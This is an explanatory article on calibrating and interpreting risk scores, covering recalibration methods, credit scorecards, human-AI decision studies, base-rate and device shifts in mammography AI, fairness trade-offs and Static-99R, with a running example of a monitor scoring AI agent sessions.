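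*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the three-part split becomes useless when every forecast is different. Each case is then a group of one with an observed frequency of 0 or 1, so resolution equals uncertainty and the reliability term equals the whole Brier score. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this by first recalibrating the forecasts with the isotonic regression described below, then measuring how much the score improves.

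### Four ways to convert a score

Neural networks often need this conversion. Guo and colleagues found an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 categories, compared with 4.9% for a much older and simpler design. The newer network was more accurate but overconfident. However, the review of calibration metrics cites evidence that some recent designs are among the best calibrated.

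All the methods below require cases with known outcomes that the developer didn't use to train the system. Those cases also have to resemble the ones the system will score later, since calibration tends to get worse when the data change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

In **binning**, the developer divides the scores into bands, counts the outcomes in each and uses the observed frequency as the probability. Scores of 60, 62 and 79 all get 12.5%. With few harmful cases, the frequencies become very noisy. If the company had investigated only a tenth of its sessions, in the same proportions, the top band would contain six sessions, three of them harmful, and the 95% interval would run from about 19% to 81%. Narrower bands would make the frequencies noisier, and a band with no harmful sessions would get a probability of exactly 0.

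In **Platt scaling**, the developer fits a logistic regression with the raw score z as its only input, choosing a and b to make the observed outcomes most likely: q = 1/(1 + e^(−(az + b))). In the monitoring example, if every session is assigned its band's midpoint score, a is about 0.0839 and b is about −7.70. The curve gives 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.9%, 13.9% and 46.3% at the five midpoints, close to the observed frequencies.

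For a score of 62, though, the curve gives 7.6%, because 62 is near the bottom of its band. For a 79 it gives 25.5%. Platt scaling can distinguish scores within a band because it uses all 100 harmful sessions to estimate just two numbers. To do this, it assumes that the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line with the score. The 95% interval around the 7.6% is only about 6% to 9%, but that interval assumes the relationship really is a straight line. With very few harmful cases, the slope becomes unreliable. If every harmful session scored higher than every harmless one, the best-fitting slope, a, would grow without limit and the curve would become a step from 0 to 1.

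**Isotonic regression** assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. The usual algorithm sorts the cases by score and starts with each case as its own group. Whenever a group has a higher frequency than the next one up, the algorithm merges the two and averages their outcomes. Suppose six sessions, from lowest to highest score, have outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third outcome is higher than the fourth, so the algorithm merges those two sessions, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

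The algorithm sets the bins itself, but it also gives the top two sessions a probability of 1 on the evidence of just two cases. Every session that scores below the lowest-scoring harmful one gets a probability of 0. The flexibility helps when there is plenty of data. When Nizri and colleagues calibrated a rain forecast on roughly 14,500 days of Australian weather, Platt scaling cut its ECE from 0.089 to 0.038, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.008.

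**Temperature scaling** adjusts the logits, which are the raw numbers that a classification network computes, one per category, and then converts into probabilities. The developer divides all the logits by a single positive number T, chosen to fit the held-out outcomes. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and no value of T changes the network's first choice. On the 110-layer network, Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, compared with 2.7% for binning and 5.0% for isotonic regression. A more flexible method, which estimated over 10,000 numbers from 5,000 images, raised the ECE to 25.5%.

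Temperature scaling estimates only one number, which protects it from noise, but it can't correct a wrong base rate. The monitor trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions gave one session a 0.62 when the risk in use was 1.6%. With two categories, dividing the logits by T moves every probability towards or away from 0.5 but never across it, so the 0.62 would stay above 0.5 for any T. Platt scaling, applied to the log-odds, can correct this with a = 1 and b = ln(1/99), or about −4.6.

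### Points that double the odds

Lenders have a way of giving points a fixed meaning without showing a probability. They calculate a credit score as

score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

where the odds are the number of customers who repay for each one who doesn't. The lender chooses how many points should double the odds. Doubling the odds adds ln 2 to their logarithm, so the factor has to be that number of points divided by ln 2.

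Datrics' *Scorecard*, the manual for a scoring program, gives a typical scale where 600 points mean odds of 50 to 1 and each additional 20 points doubles the odds. The factor is 20/0.693 = 28.85, and the offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln 50 = 487.1.

| Score | Customers who repay for each who doesn't | Probability of not repaying |
|---|---|---|
| 560 | 12.5 | 7.4% |
| 580 | 25 | 3.8% |
| 600 | 50 | 2.0% |
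| 620 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 660 | 400 | 0.25% |

A difference of 20 points means the same thing anywhere on this scale, which makes it an interval scale in Stevens's sense. Rounding scores to whole numbers has little effect, because half a point changes the odds by less than 2%.

The lender's formula reverses Platt scaling, using a linear function to convert log-odds into a score. The company with the AI agent could describe its monitor's scores the same way. On the curve fitted above, the odds of harm double about every eight points, which an analyst could remember more easily than a table of probabilities.

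The reference point is still a choice. Andreas, a user on the support forum of the software company SAS, describes a setting in which odds of 50 to 1 correspond to 200 points instead of 600. The same applicant could have either score, and nothing on the screen would show which scale the lender used. DZone's *credit scoring analytics and scorecard development* says that businesses often want one range for all their scorecards so that a given score means the same level of risk on each.

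If the model's estimated odds are wrong, a 600 will not mean 50 to 1, however carefully the lender has chosen the offset. Lenders therefore compare scores with actual repayments in an odds chart. Experian's *constant dollars at risk* includes one for VantageScore 3, an American credit score. The chart shows 272.5 good outcomes per bad one for scores from 789 to 799, and 609 for scores from 815 to 823. Between the midpoints of these ranges, the odds double about every 21 or 22 points.

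Newer machine-learning models make the conversion harder because their outputs may not line up with the log-odds of an older scorecard. *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (2025) fits a curve with squared and cubed terms so that a new score matches an existing one's range and odds. The paper describes the published research on scaling credit scores as rather sparse, even though lenders use the technique widely.

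### What a calibrated probability leaves open

The constant forecast of 1% is calibrated and has an ECE of 0, but its AUC is 0.5, so it can't help anyone decide which session to open first. A vendor that advertises only a low calibration error could, in principle, be selling a score that always equals the base rate, so a buyer should also ask for a measure of discrimination, such as AUC.

A calibrated probability also describes a group of cases, and the same case belongs to many groups. The session that scored 62 has a risk of 1% when grouped with all 10,000 sessions, 12.5% when grouped with its band, and 7.6% on the fitted curve. Gopalan and Hu point out that two calibrated forecasters can give 60% and 30% chances of rain for the same day, because each number is an average over a different set of days. For this reason, *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and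 colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a chosen way of grouping cases. Choosing the grouping is an old difficulty in probability, known as the reference class problem.

A reviewer may care about a different group from the one the frequency describes. Suppose that half of the 240 sessions in the band involved access to customer records, and that 28 of the 30 harmful sessions were in that half. The risk would be 23% with such access and under 2% without it. An analyst who can see the access log can take this difference into account, but the band's overall rate of 12.5% does not reflect it.

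### Are calibrated probabilities best for a human partner?

The umbrella argument applies to someone who relies on the forecast alone. Reviewers usually have their own information and opinions, and since 2022 several researchers have questioned whether calibrated probabilities serve them best.

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) ran experiments asking people questions such as which of two cities a photograph showed. Each person marked an answer and their confidence in it on a slider, saw advice, and could then revise their response. The advice was really the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074. People changed their response about half the time.

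The researchers fitted a model of how people responded to advice and used it to search for the confidence display that would lead to the best final answers. They adjusted the confidence with a two-parameter function, much like Platt scaling, but fitted it to the model's predictions of people's final answers. The fitted function exaggerated the confidence of the advice. In a new experiment with 50 Americans on each of four tasks, people who saw the exaggerated confidence improved more overall than those who saw the original. In a British repeat of two of the tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher for people who saw the exaggerated confidence.

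This is probably because the adviser was more accurate than the participants. On their own, participants were right 64% to 73% of the time, depending on the task, while the advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped. The gains were also larger on tasks where the advice was more accurate. The same exaggeration would do harm if the reviewer were the better judge. Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't test experts. They agree that their display can mislead users and say the method isn't suitable for practical use yet. By contrast, *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that people used an underconfident AI's advice too little and gained less accuracy from it.

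*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) offers a theoretical explanation for why calibrated confidence may not lead to the best decisions. It assumes that a sensible person becomes more willing to act as either their own confidence or the AI's goes up. It proves that, in some situations, no such person can make the best decisions, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated.

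A contrived example shows how this can happen. A reviewer forms a low or high suspicion of each session, then sees a 30% or 60% probability of harm. The reviewer wants to block any session that is more likely than not to be harmful. Each cell below has 100 sessions.

| | AI gives 30% | AI gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's suspicion is low | 0 harmful | 80 harmful |
| Reviewer's suspicion is high | 60 harmful | 40 harmful |

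The AI is calibrated, since 60 of the 200 sessions it scores at 30% are harmful, as are 120 of the 200 it scores at 60%. The reviewer's suspicion is informative too, with harm in 40% of the low-suspicion row and 50% of the high-suspicion row. The best policy is to block the cells with 60 and 80 harmful sessions and allow the other two, which gives 300 correct decisions out of 400. But this means blocking suspicious sessions when the AI gives 30% and allowing them when it gives 60%. A reviewer who refuses to do that can get at most 280 right.

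The proposed remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the reviewer's own confidence, a form of multicalibration (calibration within many groups at once). The screen would then show 0% or 80% after a low suspicion and 60% or 40% after a high one, and the reviewer could block everything above 50%. This requires the reviewer to record a judgement before seeing the AI's. It also requires enough known outcomes at every level of confidence, and splitting 100 harmful sessions among several levels would bring back the noise described above.

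The evidence for the remedy is weaker than the evidence for the problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed data from Vodrahalli's group and counted how often the outcome became less likely as both the person's and the AI's confidence rose. People with AI advice beat the AI alone on only one of four tasks, the one with the fewest such reversals. The tasks may differ in many other ways, and the researchers advised caution.

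Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) followed up with an experiment on 703 people in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, then an AI's probability, and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. In three groups the AI was perfectly calibrated, and the researchers biased which cards people saw to vary how well its confidence aligned with theirs. When their first guess was wrong, participants in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess than those in the worst-aligned group. However, this manipulation changed people's evidence, whereas a designer can usually change only the AI's number. In the fourth group, where the researchers changed that number through multicalibration, the gain was about two points.

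Alignment may matter more over time. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, studied how quickly someone could learn the best decision rule from experience. With 4 levels of personal confidence and 100 possible AI probabilities, a person may have to learn what to do for each of 400 combinations. If personal confidence and the AI probabilities are perfectly aligned, the person only has to learn four thresholds. The proof assumes that the person eventually learns the true outcome of every case, but a reviewer of AI sessions usually doesn't.

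Nalisnick and colleagues found a related problem with systems that automatically merge a person's answer with a model's probabilities. They proved that two existing methods can preserve the model's calibration but generally not the person's. One reason is that the person supplies only a label, such as "harmful", without saying how sure they are.

In two experiments, using rain and loan tasks with 30 or 35 people per condition, Nizri and colleagues found that calibrating a model changed neither people's trust in it nor how closely their actions followed its predictions. They then adjusted the displayed probabilities for a known tendency to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. On the curve they used, people treat 12.5% as if it were about 19%, so a screen would have to show roughly 6% for people to read it as 12.5%. With this adjustment, people's actions followed the calibrated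 model more closely, which does not necessarily mean they made better decisions. An auditor who compared the displayed 6% with the outcomes would also find that harm occurred about twice as often as displayed.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested what people retain from a display after it is removed. In the experiment, 300 novices judged whether white blood cells were cancerous, practised with a model that was 94% accurate, and were then tested without it. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. A second group saw recalibrated probabilities, which were more extreme, and a third saw only the predicted category. Only the first group became better calibrated, with the reliability part of their Brier score falling from about 0.063 to 0.041. They did not improve more than the other groups at telling the cells apart. The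 novices had started out far too confident, and the cautious probabilities seem mainly to have led them to give less extreme answers.

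## How a score's meaning changes between sites, groups and versions

In the monitoring example, 12.5% of the sessions that scored between 60 and 79 were harmful. That frequency came from one company's sessions, scored by one version of the monitor. Different sessions or a new version can change how often sessions that score 62 are harmful, but the reviewer will still see only a 62.

### When the base rate changes

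Base rates vary with the season, the place and the way people select cases, as *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) notes. Bayes' theorem gives the effect on a score:

odds of harm at a given score = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of harmful sessions that get the score, divided by the share of harmless sessions that get it. In the example, 30 of the 100 harmful sessions and 210 of the 9,900 harmless ones fell in the 60–79 band, so the ratio is 0.30/0.0212, or about 14.1. The base-rate odds of harm are 1 to 99. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives odds of 0.143, or a probability of 12.5%.

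Suppose the company moves the monitor to a product where only 0.1% of sessions are harmful, and the distribution of scores stays the same among harmful sessions and among harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is still 14.1, but the base-rate odds are now 1 to 999. The odds of harm in the band drop to 0.0142, a probability of about 1.4%. In the top band, the risk falls from 50% to 9%.

If the base rate goes from p to q, the general rule is

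new odds = old odds × [q/(1 − q)] ÷ [p/(1 − p)]

The rule multiplies the odds at every score by the same factor, about 0.1 in this case. On the Platt curve fitted earlier, this is equivalent to lowering every session's score by about 28 points. A session that scores about 90 is now as risky as one that scored 62 before.

Lenders often use this formula, according to *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025). Multiplying the probabilities instead of the odds can give impossible results. If the base rate tripled to 3%, tripling the top band's 50% would give 150%, while the odds formula gives 75%.

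The formula is correct only if the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. The AUC would then stay the same too, so a changed AUC rules the assumption out. The company can also check the scores before it knows any outcomes. If the assumption holds, the top band should shrink from 60 sessions per 10,000 to about 33. If it still contains 60, something else has changed. For instance, harm might have become ten times rarer in every band, which would make the risk in the top band 5% instead of 9%. Both risks fit an overall base rate of 0.1%, which is why Tasche describes recalibrating to a known base rate as a problem without a unique solution.

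In medicine the assumption often fails. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed where disease is common typically catches a smaller share of cases, and raises fewer false alarms, when it is used where disease is rare. Something similar could happen to the monitor. If harm is rarer because a new filter blocks the crudest attacks, the remaining attacks are subtler and probably score lower.

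Base rates also explain only part of the gap between the two studies of Epic's Deterioration Index described earlier. The higher base rate among COVID-19 patients alone would raise the share of flagged patients who had the outcome from 16% to about 33%, far below the observed 74%.

The new base rate may be unknown. Methods such as the one in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) estimate it from the scores of new cases, without knowing their outcomes. This is difficult when harm is rare. The company would expect about 33 of every 10,000 sessions to fall in the top band if 0.1% of sessions were harmful, and about 30 if none were. Chance variation could easily hide that difference.

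### One cut-off on three makes of machine

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested whether one cut-off works on X-ray machines from different manufacturers in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. They ran 22,673 mammograms from six sites in a Swiss breast-screening programme through ProFound AI, a commercial program that scores each examination from 0 to 100. Radiologists had found 115 cancers at screening, and doctors diagnosed another 15 within a year. The researchers chose the cut-off with the highest combined sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) and specificity (the share of cancer-free examinations left unflagged). For all machines together, this cut-off was 23.

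| | Siemens | Philips | GE | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 | 22,673 |
| Median score | 10 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Median score of cancers found at screening | 75 | 28 | 74 | 67 |
| Flagged at a cut-off of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% | 18.6% |
| Screening cancers missed at 23 | 2 of 62 | 12 of 33 | 2 of 20 | 16 of 115 |
| Machine's own best cut-off | 37 | 16 | 30 | |
| Flagged at own cut-off | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% | 12.7% |
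| Screening cancers missed at own cut-off | 4 of 62 | 8 of 33 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 115 |

Scores on the Philips machines averaged about ten points lower than on the Siemens ones, even after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and medical history. Base rates don't explain the difference, since radiologists found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 examinations on the Philips machines and 5.3 on the Siemens ones. The base-rate formula can't correct the scores, because they were lower both for women with cancer and for women without it.

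At the shared cut-off, about 8% of the flagged Philips examinations had cancer, compared with 2.4% of the flagged Siemens ones. Cancer was also more common among unflagged Philips examinations, at about 2.2 per 1,000 compared with 0.8 per 1,000 for Siemens. A radiologist used to Siemens images could easily dismiss a score of 28 on a Philips image, although half the screening cancers on Philips images scored 28 or less. Neither the programme nor its radiologists had known that the scores differed.

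With separate cut-offs, the software flagged almost a third fewer examinations and missed two fewer screening cancers overall. The cut-offs would probably perform less well in practice, because the researchers chose and tested them on the same examinations. The software still missed 8 of the 33 screening cancers on the Philips machines. Blum and colleagues suspect that it was trained on too few Philips images, since an executive at the vendor had said that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

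Recall rates can differ even between two models of mammography machine from the same manufacturer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on British examinations, Google's software recalled 10.9% of the women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. Image-processing settings may matter too. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) set out to count how often these settings vary across the United Kingdom.

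### Women with earlier surgery or biopsy clips

A vendor's stated frequencies can be wrong for some patients at a single hospital. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) studied 24,427 screening mammograms at Johns Hopkins. The hospital uses Transpara, which gives each examination a raw score from 1 to 98 and sorts the scores into three bands. The vendor states an expected cancer rate for each band. The researchers compared women who had had breast surgery, women with only a biopsy clip (a small marker that doctors leave in the breast after taking a sample) and women with neither.

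| Band | Vendor's expected cancers per 1,000 | Found: neither | Found: surgery | Found: clip only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (up to 42) | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Intermediate (43–74) | 4 | 10.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Elevated (75–98) | 167 | 136 | 48.5 | 49.4 |

Even among the 19,287 women with neither, the cancer rates in the two lower bands were about two and a half times what the vendor expected, while the rate in the top band was lower than expected. A different base rate alone would not explain this, because it would move all three rates in the same direction. Unless the vendor counted cancers differently, the score separated high-risk from low-risk women less sharply than the vendor's figures imply.

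For women with surgery or a clip, the vendor's figure for the top band was more than three times the observed rate. The difference came from false alarms, as the software rated about 6% of cancer-free examinations in these two groups as elevated, compared with 2.7% among women with neither. In some examples it had marked the clip or an old scar. Cancer was about equally common in all three groups, at 8 or 9 per 1,000, and the software put about 90% of cancers in the upper two bands in each.

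Ambinder and colleagues conclude that an elevated score means "roughly half the cancer risk" in these women, but the ratio in their tables is a little over a third. The exact ratio is uncertain because the top band contained only 17 cancers across the two groups. But 167 per 1,000 is clearly too high, given 95% intervals of roughly 25 to 94 per 1,000.

### Calibration within groups and equal error rates

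A score is calibrated within groups if each stated probability matches the observed frequency of the outcome in every group. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, write this as P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r, where Y is the outcome, R the score and G the group.

This property was at the centre of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to assess how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that both were right, and that the first result followed from the second. The error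 rates obey the equation

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

A score's positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who get flagged, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders who don't. If PPV is the same in two groups but their base rates of reoffending differ, FPR and FNR can't both be the same. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

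The differences can be large. In an invented example, a tool gives everyone a risk of either 60% or 20%, and both numbers are exactly right in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 60% | 75 people, 45 reoffend | 25 people, 15 reoffend |
| Scored 20% | 25 people, 5 reoffend | 75 people, 15 reoffend |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Non-reoffenders scored 60% | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
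| Reoffenders scored 20% | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for the scores themselves, without any cut-off. A score can meet three conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The conditions are calibration within groups, equal average scores for reoffenders in both groups, and equal average scores for non-reoffenders in both groups. The scores in the table don't meet the third condition, because non-reoffenders average 44% in group A and 26% in group B. A score can come close to meeting all three only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

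More accurate prediction reduces the conflict. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) showed that if a score is calibrated overall, a weighted sum of the miscalibration within groups and the two differences in average score equals the Brier score times a measure of how unevenly the outcome is spread between the groups. In the table, this total is 0.20 × 0.208, or about 0.042. Halving the Brier score would halve the total, but changing the score without improving its accuracy can only replace one kind of unfairness with another.

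Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) proved in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that a score calibrated within groups can sometimes still give equal error rates across groups at one chosen cut-off. Suppose a more accurate tool scores people in group A at 80% or 20% and people in group B at about 63% or 10%. With the right number of people at each score, both groups can have false-positive and false-negative rates of 20% at a cut-off of 50%. A flag then means a higher risk in group A than in group B, but a reviewer who sees the probabilities can see that difference.

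Calibration within groups is more useful to someone reading a score, because without it the same number means different risks for people in different groups. But it doesn't show that the score is fair. Kleinberg and colleagues define reoffending as a future arrest. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, a score calibrated for arrests can still overstate that group's offending.

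None of this justifies the Transpara results. The three groups of women had almost equal base rates, so the theorem doesn't rule out a score that is calibrated in all three and has similar error rates.

### What a software update does to "a 3"

Transpara gives each examination a score from 1 to 10. The vendor sets this scale so that roughly 10% of examinations get each score, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, a study of the tool's use in screening. The score is therefore a rank, and radiologists have to learn from experience what a 3 usually looks like and how often it turns out to be cancer. That experience may no longer apply after an update.

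The most direct way to check whether a score means the same thing in two versions is to score the same cases with both. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, using versions 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The table counts cancers found at screening and those diagnosed between screenings.

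| Score | Version 1.7: examinations | Cancers | Per 1,000 | Version 2.1: examinations | Cancers | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,347 | 14 | 1.0 | 10,563 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 5,930 | 1 | 0.2 | 10,684 | 15 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 13,166 | 9 | 0.7 | 11,074 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 13,334 | 80 | 6.0 | 11,546 | 55 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 11,963 | 732 | 61.2 | 12,605 | 778 | 61.7 |

A score of 3 had about the same cancer rate in both versions, as did a score of 10, but the rate for a score of 2 was eight times as high in the new version. Some of that difference is chance, because these low scores involve very few cancers. In the old version, a score of 1 had a higher cancer rate than a score of 3.

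Many individual scores can also change between versions even when the totals are similar. Of the 200 cancers diagnosed between screenings, the old version gave 90 the top score of 10 and the new version gave 89 that score, but 24 cancers had lost the top score and 23 had gained it. A radiologist who looks up an old examination after an update may find a different score for the same images.

Comparing separate studies of each version gives weaker evidence. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) reviewed such studies and found more false alarms and fewer missed cancers with later versions of Transpara, but the studies also differed in their patients and methods.

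Once both versions have scored the same cases, a company can match their scores by workload or by risk. Suppose the company with the AI agent updates its monitor and rescores the 10,000 sessions. The old version put 300 sessions at 60 or above, and the new one puts 300 at 71 or above. Matching 60 to 71 keeps the workload the same. But if the new version ranks sessions better, its 300 will include more harmful sessions than the 60 among the old version's 300, so a new 71 and an old 60 won't mean the same risk. To match the risk, the company has to count outcomes again under the new version, using sessions that the developer didn't train it on. A company that replaces a judge model can link the old and new scores in the same way.

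A reviewer also needs to know how the vendor configured the bands. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a German study of Transpara 1.7.3 in which a suspicious region with a score of 60 or more gave the examination the highest score, 10. At Johns Hopkins, which used version 1.7.4-A, the elevated band started at 75. A score of 62 therefore put a woman in the top category in the German study and the middle one at Johns Hopkins.

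### Recalibrating and monitoring for drift

When a score's meaning has changed, the smallest repair is to recalibrate only the intercept. On a Platt curve, this means changing b and keeping the slope a, which multiplies the odds at every score by the same factor. This recalibration needs only an estimate of the new base rate. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) recommends estimating that rate first, then recalibrating, then setting the decision rule. If the company investigates every session with at least a 10% risk, the drop in the base rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise its cut-off from about 66 to about 93.

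Changing the intercept doesn't correct other errors. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in the log-odds stays the same size when the base rate changes, so a monitor that reports twice the true odds of harm at one site will also do so at the next. If the scores are too extreme or too cautious, the slope needs to change as well. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) describes rescaling an image classifier's outputs because they were miscalibrated even without a change in the base rate. The Johns Hopkins results for women without surgery or clips also require a new slope, because the rates rose in two bands and fell in the third.

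Neither repair changes the order of cases from one site or machine. On the Philips machines, catching more cancers with the same software requires flagging more women. Improving the order requires a full refit, in which the developer retrains the model on cases from the new setting, and this takes far more known outcomes than either repair. At a base rate of 0.1%, 10,000 sessions contain about ten harmful ones, which is enough to estimate the base rate roughly but not to retrain a model. A refit also creates a new version, which the company then has to link to the old one.

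A cut-off set on old data can fail on newer data. Kelly and colleagues set cut-offs for Google's software using data from 2016, then ran it at 12 London screening sites in 2023 without letting it affect anyone's care. The software recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks the researchers raised the cut-offs, and the software's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The software still ranked cases well, with an AUC of 0.98 in both the older and newer data, but its scores had shifted relative to the cut-offs.

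The researchers could react in two weeks because they could measure the recall rate without waiting for outcomes. Accuracy takes much longer to check. The whole trial included only 73 cancers in 9,266 examinations, and results varied a lot from week to week.

A steady flag rate is weak evidence that nothing has changed. In the monitoring example, the tenfold drop in harm would reduce the number of sessions scoring 60 or more only from 300 to about 248 per 10,000, but the share of those sessions that were harmful would fall from 20% to 2.4%. To detect that fall, the company has to keep investigating a sample of sessions. It can also rescore a fixed set of old sessions at regular intervals. If their scores change, the software or its settings have changed. If their scores stay the same while the flag rate changes, the incoming sessions have changed.

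## Comparison groups, reference systems and described levels

Tying a score to an observed frequency requires investigators and sometimes years of waiting for outcomes. Many organisations give scores meaning by comparison instead. They report how a case ranks among other cases, how its risk compares with the average, how a system compares with another named system, or which written description fits the case best.

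In the monitoring example, 9,700 of the 10,000 sessions scored below 60, so a session with a 62 scored higher than at least 97% of sessions. The company could report that before anyone had investigated any sessions. Once investigators have counted the harmful sessions, it can add that the session's band has 12.5 times the average risk. Both statements are true, but either one alone makes the session sound worse than it is, because 210 of the 240 sessions in the band were harmless. The percentile would be the same if every session were harmless, since some sessions always rank in the top 3%. The ratio leaves out the average risk, which is only 1%.

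The frequency can mislead in the other direction. A reviewer who sees only "12.5%" may decide that the session is probably fine, without knowing that it is among the 300 highest-scoring of 10,000 sessions.

Percentiles and ratios can also hide a change in the base rate. Suppose again that the company moves the monitor to a product where 0.1% of sessions are harmful, and that harmful and harmless sessions each score as they did before.

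| Statement about a score of 62 | 1% of sessions harmful | 0.1% of sessions harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions scoring below its band | 97% | 97.5% |
| Risk in its band compared with the average | 12.5 times | 14 times |
| Risk in its band | 12.5% | 1.4% |

A reviewer who saw only the first two rows would notice almost no difference, although the risk had fallen about ninefold.

A risk ratio also depends on the comparison group. Most sessions fall in the lowest band, where one in 1,000 was harmful. The band containing the 62 has 12.5 times the risk of the average session and 125 times the risk of a typical one.

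### Four ways to report a Static-99R score

Static-99R is a ten-item checklist for estimating whether a man with a sexual offence on his record will be charged with or convicted of another. An evaluator adds up points for facts such as his age at release, his earlier sexual offences and whether any victim was a stranger, for a total between −3 and 12. If one man reoffends and another doesn't, the first has the higher score about 70% of the time. *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators’ Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives evaluators four kinds of reference point for each score.

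| Score | Percentile | Rate compared with a score of 2 | Routine samples: 5 years | Routine samples: 10 years | High-risk samples: 5 years | High-risk samples: 10 years | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0.52 | 2.2% | 3.6% | 7.2% | 13.0% | II, below average |
| 2 | 48 | 1.00 | 4.6% | 7.2% | 11.3% | 19.1% | III, average |
| 4 | 80 | 1.94 | 9.2% | 13.9% | 17.3% | 27.3% | IVa, above average |
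| 6 | 94 | 3.77 | 17.6% | 25.0% | 25.7% | 37.3% | IVb, well above average |

The percentiles come from 2,011 Canadian men. Many of them had the same score, so the table counts half of the ties as lower. For a score of 2, 39.6% of the men scored lower and 17.5% scored the same, so the percentile is 48. An evaluator could truthfully write that a man with this score scored higher than 40% of the group, or that 57% scored no higher than he did. The workbook's own sample report describes a score of 6 as higher than 94% of the group, but only 92.4% scored lower.

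The ratios compare the reoffending rate at each score with the rate at the median score, 2. Each extra point multiplies the rate by about 1.39, and a man who scores 6 reoffends at 3.8 times the rate of a man who scores 2. Compared with the average man in the routine samples, the ratio for a 6 is only 2.6, because 6.7% of all the men (483 of 7,244) reoffended within five years, compared with 4.6% of those who scored 2. In the high-risk samples, the ten-year rate for a 6 is less than twice the rate for a 2. Helmus and colleagues describe the ratios as reasonably stable across places and follow-up times, but they calculated them from routine samples only.

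The absolute rates depend most on the comparison group. The high-risk samples consist of men the authorities had already picked out as dangerous or in need of treatment. These men reoffended more often than others with the same score, presumably because they had problems that the ten items don't cover. Helmus and colleagues recommend the routine samples for most cases. An evaluator who uses the high-risk rates should have evidence of such problems, for example from STABLE-2007, a separate assessment of risk factors that can change. The high-risk rates are also less certain. The ten-year figures come from 350 men, and the 95% interval for a score of 6 runs from 30.5% to 44.7%.

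Time changes the meaning of a Static-99R score too. If a man lives in the community for years without a new sexual offence, his score stays the same but his estimated risk falls. A conviction for a nonsexual crime sets that decline back by 3.3 years.

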